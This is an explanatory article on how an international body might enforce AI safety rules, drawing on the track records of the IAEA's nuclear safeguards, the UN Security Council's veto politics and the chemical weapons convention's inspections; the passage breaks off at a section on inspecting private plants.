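# International enforcement of AI safety rules, and why such powers have usually followed disasters

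## What powers can an international body hold?

Under international enforcement of AI safety rules, a body created by several governments could check whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI development, and could punish or stop breaches. As of December 2026, no such body exists. Governments have created comparable bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons and other hazards, and the records of those bodies are the best evidence of what an AI body could do. A common claim is that governments give such bodies real power only after a disaster. If so, enforceable AI rules may have to wait for a catastrophe.

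Suppose governments agree that nobody may train an AI model above a certain size without first passing a safety test. If a company trains one anyway, its own government could stop it, provided it had passed a law on the subject and wanted to apply it. The options are much more limited when a government secretly breaks the rule, and they depend on what that government agreed to beforehand.

### What the rules would cover

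Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running enormous numbers of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting each model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training happens in data centres, which house thousands of specialised chips along with their power and cooling. Private companies build nearly all frontier models. The strongest come from the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their closest rivals.

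Rules for these models can address safety, which concerns accidental harm, or security, which concerns misuse, theft of a model's weights, and military use. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that more than 20 nations, including China and the United States, acknowledged risks from both deliberate misuse and unintended misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not want) at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. A developer usually has its own reasons to avoid an accident, though competition may tempt it to cut corners. Security rules call for more intrusive checks, because a government that wants a military advantage has a reason to cheat and to hide it.

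### The powers, from weakest to strongest

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, sorts existing and proposed bodies by function, such as building scientific consensus, coordinating policy or enforcing restrictions. Ranking their powers by how much control a state gives up shows more clearly who could stop a breach.

1. A body can collect information and assess it, with no say over what anyone does next. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works this way. Its motto is "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".
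2. It can set standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission maintains codes of practice on food production, labelling and safety, which countries recognise but which the commission cannot enforce.
3. It can receive declarations, the reports that states file about their own conduct. The secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, keeps a database of national import and export reports.
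4. It can inspect, which means sending its own people to look. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to its member states.
5. It can find a breach, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, can make such a finding.
6. It can impose a cost. The United Nations Security Council did so when it ordered sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme.
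7. It can act directly on the ground. UN peacekeepers monitored a ceasefire in Western Sahara for 35 years, which is a mild form of this power. The strong form is armed force.

Monitoring includes collecting information, receiving declarations and inspecting. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is following a specific rule, and it may result in a formal finding of breach. Enforcement begins only when somebody penalizes the party at fault or physically stops what it is doing.

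Few treaty bodies have imposed penalties on their own authority. Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their export controls. In their summary of how each handled a suspected breach, only one penalty came from within the treaty system, when Syria lost certain rights and privileges under the chemical weapons treaty. The Security Council imposed the sanctions on Iran.

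### Consent, and how a rule reaches a company

An international body has only the powers that states give it, usually by treaty. After negotiators adopt a text, each state decides whether to accept it, in most cases by ratification, a formal act that often needs a vote in the national parliament. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has few obligations beyond avoiding acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that accepted it, unless another state expressly takes on an obligation in writing or the rule becomes customary international law.

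Consent can also be partial. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters particular clauses for that state. Amendments normally bind only the parties that accept them. This is a problem for AI, because a technical threshold could become obsolete before every state has ratified it. A treaty can avoid this problem by letting a technical body update the thresholds, but states must agree to that arrangement in advance too.

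Companies are not parties to treaties between states, so a treaty's rules reach them through national law. The state first accepts the treaty, then puts the rule into its own law, backed by a regulator, a licence or a criminal penalty. If the legislature never passes that law, the state is in breach, because it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but the company may have done nothing illegal. UN sanctions work the same way. After the Security Council adopts them, as Wasil and colleagues explain, each member state has to apply them nationally and report back on what it has done. International inspectors enter privately owned plants, but they rely on the host government for access.

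States can also withdraw their consent. The best-known exit clause is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons. A party may leave if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the wording to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons.

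How much those additions restrain a state is debatable. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* that the right is not unconditional. The text gives their view some support, since the events must concern the treaty's subject and the state must name them, but the clause leaves the decision to the departing state. The notice period clearly gives other governments three months to bargain, threaten or prepare. A treaty with no exit clause is harder to leave, because a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

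Iran shows how the NPT's withdrawal clause can be a source of pressure. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were discussing leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later one of them, Azizi, said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the authorities, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

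A government can escape scrutiny without formally leaving a treaty. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems, but Wasil and colleagues note that compliance was harder to confirm without inspections.

### Binding rules and enforced rules

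A binding AI treaty creates a legal duty for the states that accept it, but that does not guarantee they will comply. The treaty may have no means of detecting violations or penalizing them.

The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates the gap. Its ban is binding, but it has no formal process for inspection or verification and relies on what states choose to share. The Soviet Union joined but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a failure of verification, which seems right but incomplete. Even if the breach had been detected, the other parties would still have had to decide what to do about a nuclear-armed superpower.

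A rule can also influence states without being binding. Governments may copy a voluntary standard into their own law, or refuse to trade with those who ignore it. Treaty bodies can also offer benefits that give states a reason to remain members. The IAEA helps its members with civilian nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. These benefits work on states that value them, but when a state would rather have what the treaty forbids, treaty bodies mostly have to turn to the Security Council.

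### The Security Council and the veto

The Council's authority comes from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Under Article 25, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council is unusual because it can impose a new legal duty on a state that voted against that duty or had no vote on it. The state already consented in general terms when it joined the UN.

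The strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Security Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations and communications (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it may take military action by air, sea or land, including a blockade (Article 42). The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts Chapter VII enforcement from this rule. A training run in a private data centre seems to be a domestic matter unless the Council decides that it threatens the peace. It is easier to imagine the Council deciding this about a stolen model or a cyberweapon than about a careless developer, so the Council is better suited to enforcing security rules than safety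 rules.

The Council has no army, so when it wants to use force it has to find governments willing to supply it. The founders expected members to commit troops in advance through special agreements under Article 43, but the great powers' military chiefs could not settle the terms. In their 1947 report they agreed on only 25 of 41 articles, according to doc.surf's wiki article *Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter*, and no state ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

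The UN Security Council has ten members that serve two-year terms and five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision.

In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend for one year the panel of experts that tracked compliance with UN sanctions on Iran. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) records that eleven Security Council members voted for the proposal, enough to pass it without the veto, and that Somalia and Pakistan abstained. The two sides also disagreed about whether the sanctions were still in force. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran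 sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia held that the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025, while France held that the sanctions had legally returned a month earlier, under a clause for restoring them. On the French view, every UN member still has a binding duty to apply the sanctions but no longer has the experts who reported on evasion.

The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and none has a veto, debated the Security Council veto over Iran on 1 October. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It can make the states concerned explain themselves in public, but it cannot override the veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

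Even a mission on the ground lasts only as long as the Security Council keeps renewing it. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have ended the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed without a veto, with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026) wrote in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the mandate was due to expire the next day.

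Treaty bodies depend on the unreliable UN Security Council because their members have rarely been willing to create another institution with similar powers. The IAEA is typical in that it can report a state to the Council but cannot order sanctions or force. When the Council is deadlocked, coercion is left to individual governments, which can impose their own sanctions or launch military strikes, as the United States and Israel did against Iran in February 2026.

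The Security Council's voting rules pose a further difficulty for AI, because a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. If a smaller country hosted a forbidden training run, the Council could punish it as long as none of the five permanent members objected. Punishing the United States or China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, would require that country's own acquiescence.

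## How does the nuclear agency detect breaches, and what happens next?

The IAEA runs the most elaborate inspection system of any treaty body, and has caught some cheats and missed others. Its checks, called safeguards, include accounting, inspection and surveillance, and are meant to show that no government is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Staff in Vienna do the checking, and a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states decides whether their findings amount to a breach.

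How much the agency may check depends on which agreement a state has signed, and the countries with nuclear weapons face the lightest checks. The NPT obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, volunteer only selected facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection of particular items, while North Korea admits no inspectors.

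### One year of safeguards

A government first declares its nuclear material to the agency and sends it the design of each plant, which inspectors compare with the actual building. The operator then measures all nuclear material that enters or leaves, and the national authority reports the figures to the agency. About once a year, the operator stops work and counts the material in the plant.

Inspectors then test whether the books balance. Imagine a plant that turns plutonium into reactor fuel. It opens the year with 120 kg, receives 300 kg and ships out 285 kg in fuel and waste, so 135 kg should remain. The count comes to 132 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

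MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock
= (120 + 300 − 285) − 132 = 3 kg

A 3 kg gap does not prove theft, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium sticks inside the equipment. Suppose the errors combine to a standard deviation of 2 kg. If the agency tolerates one false alarm in twenty, it will investigate any gap above 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 kg, so this plant passes. If someone had removed 8 kg, measurement error would bring the gap below 3.3 kg only about 1% of the time.

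The agency's "significant quantity" for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The agency sets a quantity for each material, and a target time for detecting the loss of that much. Most of the uranium quantities are given as the mass of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium.

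| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

The shorter times apply to material that needs little further work before use in a weapon. Some physicists think the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

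Accounting becomes less able to detect losses as plants get bigger. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95% probability, at the same false-alarm rate, the agency would need an error below about 2.4 kg. More frequent stocktaking helps, but at this scale inspectors also have to watch the process as it runs. At Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant, the government and the agency jointly operate an on-site laboratory, according to a statement by Japan's mission in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026).

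Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between visits. An inspector closes a container with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and points a camera at the places where material could leave. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing odd, the last measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, inspectors have to find the material and measure it again. Some cameras and radiation sensors now send their data straight to Vienna or a regional office, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

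During visits, inspectors check records against the nuclear material present, take their own measurements and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories can detect uranium and plutonium particles on these cloths that are too small to see, and measure how enriched they are. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, highly enriched particles in its dust are hard to explain away. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

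The agency deliberately spreads this effort unevenly. For each state, analysts map the routes by which it could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared uranium or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. They class two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term. Short routes and those involving sensitive material get more inspections. By mid-2025, the IAEA had used its latest method to draw up or update inspection plans for 45 states, all of which it had already found to show no sign of hidden activity. It had yet to adapt the method to the rest.

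The cycle ends with the IAEA drawing conclusions about most states, and these differ in how much they cover. For 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and reached a conclusion about 175. For 75 of those it reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which means it had also looked for undeclared material and found no sign of any. For another 92 with comprehensive agreements, it could vouch only for what the government had declared. For the remaining eight, which were the nuclear powers and the states outside the NPT, its conclusions covered particular facilities or items. It reached no conclusion about 15 countries with little or no nuclear material, because they still relied on an old exemption that keeps inspectors out.

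For 2025, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) again put the number of broader conclusions at 75, with evaluations still under way in 63 states. The agency could not draw any conclusion about much of Iran's previously declared material.

### Iraq and the sites it never declared

The distinction between declared and undeclared material goes back to a failure of inspections in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong with the material there. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings of the same complex. Inspectors missed it because routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities.

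The programme came to light because Iraq lost a war. The ceasefire terms that the Security Council imposed in Resolution 687 gave inspectors the right to search any site in the country. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks hauling enrichment equipment away. The inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had made a second plan, to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, and hoped to finish before anyone noticed. A detection target does little to stop such a plan if inspectors visit less often than the target assumes.

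A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but the agency had not fully used this authority. Inspectors also had few practical means of looking for undeclared material. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states may sign in addition to the comprehensive agreement. A state that accepts it must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. It must describe every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if already at the site.

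This narrowed the gap considerably, because a secret programme needs parts, ore and people, and the agency can now check declarations about all three against trade data and satellite images. Inspectors still cannot go anywhere they like. They can ask to take samples at an undeclared location, but a state that is unable to let them in need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means.

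The Protocol is also optional. By June 2026, 140 states had both agreements in force, according to Japan's mission in Vienna. Some of the states that worried inspectors most had not brought the Protocol into force. North Korea and Assad's Syria never accepted it. Iran signed it in 2003 but did not ratify it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

### The special inspection that North Korea refused

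Comprehensive agreements already included a stronger tool, the special inspection. The agency may request one at further locations if the information a state provides and routine inspections are not enough for it to do its job. Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up what its communist predecessor had done. The following year, the agency tried to carry one out against a government's will.

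North Korea had declared that it separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors found that samples of the plutonium and the waste did not match, and their chemistry suggested several operations over a longer period. American satellite photographs showed two buildings that looked like hidden waste stores, whose contents would have shown how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March announced that it was leaving the NPT.

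The agency succeeded in showing, without entering the disputed buildings, that a closed dictatorship had given a false account of its plutonium, but it had no way to go further. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council adopted a resolution that urged North Korea to reconsider but contained no sanctions. China abstained.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal, agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its reactors, and left the treaty for good in 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions on the country that month, thirteen years after the referral.

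Since then, the agency has not carried out a special inspection against a government's wishes. It could have requested one in Syria after 2008 but did not. A refusal would probably have shown how little the agency could do in response, but its caution left the question of the Syrian reactor open for years.

### Article XII.C

Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out the procedure for a breach. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to correct the breach "forthwith", and must report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend nuclear assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. If a state persistently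 violates the rules, the General Conference of all members can suspend its membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

The Board decides on breaches by a simple majority of those voting, and no state has a veto, so other members can outvote Russia and China. Unpaid contributions can also affect the count, because a member that owes two years' worth or more normally loses its vote.

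The penalties look dated because the drafters in 1956 expected the agency itself to supply much of the world's nuclear material, so that withdrawing it would hurt. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for those supply projects, and the later NPT agreements set narrower terms. A state that builds its own centrifuges loses little when the agency withdraws assistance such as training. The Board cut North Korea's assistance in 1994, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency. In 2007, the Board curtailed 22 of Iran's 55 assistance projects to comply with Security Council sanctions, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

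The Statute also sets no deadline for the report to the Council. For North Korea, and later for Syria, the Board made the finding of breach and the referral to the Council in a single resolution. With Iran, it has twice voted on the finding first and on the referral months later, which gave Iran a chance to avoid the second vote by cooperating. Under a standard safeguards agreement, the Board can also report a state if the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no material, so a government gains nothing legally by hiding the evidence.

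### The states found in breach

The Board has found six states in non-compliance.

| State and year of finding | How the breach came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors searched the country after the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme under Security Council orders; broad sanctions lasted until 2003 |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government disclosed plutonium experiments under Ceaușescu | The Board informed the Council, and nobody sought a penalty |
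| North Korea, 1993 | Agency samples contradicted the declaration | The Council urged compliance; North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya confessed after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Libya gave up its equipment, and the Board informed the Council while praising its cooperation |
| Iran, 2005 and 2025 | An opposition group revealed hidden sites in 2002, and inspectors confirmed them | Sanctions from 2006, a deal in 2015, war from 2025 and a second referral in 2026 |
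| Syria, 2011 | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007, and inspectors later found uranium traces | The Council did nothing; the Board closed the case in 2026 |

The Board has formally found six states in breach. Other counts can reach eight by treating North Korea's 2003 referral and Iran's 2025 finding as separate cases, or by adding South Korea and Egypt, which admitted undeclared experiments in 2004 and 2005. The Board criticised both countries' failures to report but never formally found either in non-compliance. South Korea had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to 77%, so the decision not to find it in non-compliance was partly political, but it had also cooperated once the matter came out.

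Syria's case ended on 9 September 2026, fifteen years after the finding. Assad's government had never explained the building that Israel destroyed at Deir al-Zor. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities took inspectors to the site and to a second, undisclosed one. The agency confirmed that the building was very likely a reactor and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. This material, about seven significant quantities, had never been under safeguards. The Board terminated the 2011 finding by consensus, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* records. The change of government produced the cooperation that neither the finding nor the Security Council had secured.

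### Iran

On the day it closed the Syrian file, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the second time. The first referral, in February 2006, shows the system working about as well as it ever has. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak, and inspectors then pieced together almost two decades of unreported nuclear work. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005. When Iran resumed enrichment work, 27 governments, including Russia and China, voted to report it to the Council.

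The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists six resolutions that the Council adopted on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. They ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions from December 2006. American and European governments went much further with their own sanctions on oil and banking. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal that capped enrichment at 3.67% and gave inspectors far more access in return for sanctions relief. Sanctions got Iran to negotiate, but it kept an enrichment programme that the Council had told it to suspend.

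The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began breaking its limits the next year, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the weapons-grade level of 90%. Inspectors could still measure the declared stockpile. They also had an older dispute with Iran over uranium traces at places it had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account of the traces and of Iran's cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) concluded that Iran had given no credible explanation for material at three sites, which the agency linked to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

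On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the twelve-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then known to be operating. As of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

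Just before the attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities, which is why the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of as many as ten bombs. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. In its February 2026 report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) recorded that it had reminded Tehran of this target at the end of July 2025, when the check on the uranium was already overdue.

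Inspectors regained some access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks, and by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But Iran did not provide the required report on the bombed sites and their material. It told the agency in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", PBS reported. A new war began on 28 February. Grossi told the Board in June that inspections had stopped in February and had resumed only at Bushehr, the civilian power station (IAEA, 2026).

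Inspections briefly seemed possible that same month, when Washington and Tehran signed an interim accord meant to lead to 60 days of talks. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that Grossi read the accord as requiring inspections, two days after Iran's deputy foreign minister had denied any plan to admit inspectors. Grossi first wanted to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were still intact, but the inspectors never got in.

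On 9 September, fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions, according to CTV News. In an interview, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the resolution "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block sanctions (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). At a Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). By early December the Council had imposed no new measures.

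Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Inspectors were indeed measuring the stockpile until Israel attacked, and Iran can reasonably fear that whatever it shows them will help someone choose targets. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also reports that Iran will not discuss monitoring while it faces military threats.

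The argument does not cover the June 2025 finding, which came before the bombs and concerned much older conduct. The safeguards agreement also has no clause that lets Iran suspend it, and Grossi sees no technical obstacle to entering the damaged sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany repeated that last point to the Board on 19 November and accused Iran of "stonewalling". In the last quarter, inspectors had again seen only Bushehr.

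### Has the agency failed?

Critics can point to many failures. The agency missed Iraq's programme, learned of Natanz from an opposition group and of Syria's reactor after Israel had bombed it, and has now lost track of enough uranium for ten bombs. Its defenders reply that its job is to verify compliance, and that punishing a breach is up to governments.

The six cases offer some support to each side. North Korea's breach is the only one that the agency's own measurements exposed first. In the other five, intelligence services, dissidents, new governments or a war exposed the breach, and the agency then confirmed and measured it. That confirmation is valuable because a neutral laboratory result persuades governments that would not take American or Israeli intelligence on trust, but it is a lesser achievement than finding a hidden plant unaided. The record is also skewed because it omits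 governments that gave up the idea of a bomb because they expected to be caught, and nobody knows how many there have been.

Enforcement has been less successful. No finding by the Board has by itself made an unwilling government open its sites. Libya gave in to threats and offers from the United States and Britain before the Board had voted. Iran made its largest concessions under sanctions that the Council began and individual states tightened. Iraq opened its sites only after a military defeat.

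More money would improve detection slightly. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, no higher in nominal terms than the year before. Somewhat more than a third goes to safeguards, and the rest to other work such as reactor safety and medicine. The agency employs about 2,500 people, but only a few hundred are inspectors, and its six-month training course produced just eleven new ones in the year to June 2025. By late 2025 members owed about €135 million in overdue contributions, close to a third of a year's regular budget. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep growing. These shortages do not explain the problem in Iran, where inspectors have long been ready to return but the government will not admit them.

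The defenders' reply is right about who failed to act after North Korea's refusal in 1993 and Syria's silence after 2011, but it separates verification from enforcement too sharply. Verification needs access, and when a government withdraws access, only pressure from other governments can restore it. In June 2026 the agency told its members that it could not report the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). A year earlier, before the most forceful attempt yet to stop the programme, the agency could report the amount of the most sensitive part of that stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram.

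## How does the chemical weapons regime inspect and punish?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and its inspectors enter private factories to check compliance. Companies run most of the plants it covers and most frontier AI projects, so in that respect it is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaty. The OPCW, the body in The Hague that applies the convention, gives no member a veto. Its members have penalised one government, Syria's, and did so four years after the gas attacks that prompted the penalty.

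### Why governments agreed to inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Talks on a full ban began in Geneva in 1968 but stalled over inspection. The United States wanted inspectors to have access to any suspicious site, which the Soviet Union regarded as licensed spying. The two countries held more than 90% of the stocks that governments later declared, so no treaty could achieve much without both.

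Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and later used nerve agents. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, and the Security Council condemned them without penalising Iraq. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians. In January 1989, 149 governments met in Paris and called for a treaty as soon as possible.

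The dates make the Halabja attack a poor explanation for the Convention. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory short-notice inspections in August 1987, seven months before the attack, while Mikhail Gorbachev was also negotiating mutual inspection of missile bases. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had. In May 1991, after a war in which American troops had carried gas masks, the United States dropped its demand to keep a small reserve until every capable country had joined. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in January 1993.

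The end of the Cold War probably contributed most to the ban, because it removed the objection that had blocked the talks for almost twenty years. Iraq's attacks kept the subject urgent and made opposing a ban embarrassing, but the superpowers were still arguing about inspections three years after the UN confirmed the attacks.

The chemical industry's support helped shape how the Chemical Weapons Convention works and get it through the US Senate. The main American chemical trade association advised on the inspection rules, and its members hosted trial visits. The firms did not want a reputation for making poison gas. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association warned that this could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the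 treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

### Declarations and lists

The Convention has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still not members in November 2025. Each member state has a vote in the annual Conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members for two-year terms. Inspectors and other staff work for the Technical Secretariat, which is led by a Director-General.

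When a state joins, it declares any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroys both while inspectors watch. The last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed by July 2023. Governments also report each year on their civilian chemical industry, and inspectors visit some sites to check these reports.

The Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical intended to kill or harm through its toxicity, so even a newly invented poison is illegal as a weapon. The Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what companies must report and how closely inspectors look. Members can change the lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, which an attacker had used in England the year before. An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad ban with adjustable thresholds.

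The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the number of industry inspections in 2025 for each type of plant. The Convention's annexes give the minimum notice for inspections.

| Type of plant | Example of a chemical | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little use except in weapons | Sarin | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some industrial use, in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 48 hours | 49 |
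| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics and once a battlefield gas | 120 hours | 10 |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | Many unlisted products | 120 hours | 130 |

Plants in the last row make nothing on the lists, but some have equipment that a government could convert to making nerve agents.

All of this depends on national law. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the government the powers it needs over companies. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), 131 member states have comprehensive legislation and the other 62 have partial measures or none.

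### Inside a private plant

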